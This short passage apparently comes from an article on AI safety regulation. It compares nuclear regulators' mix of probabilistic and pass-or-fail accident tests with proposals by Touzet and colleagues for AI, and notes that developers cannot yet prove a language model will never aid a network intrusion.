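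Nuclear regulators still combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests. A plant must show that it can survive a list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, however unlikely those accidents are. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but they acknowledge that developers can't yet give such guarantees for systems whose workings they don't understand. Nobody can show by calculation that a language model will never help someone break into a hospital's network, the way an engineer can calculate whether a plant's emergency cooling will cope with a broken pipe.
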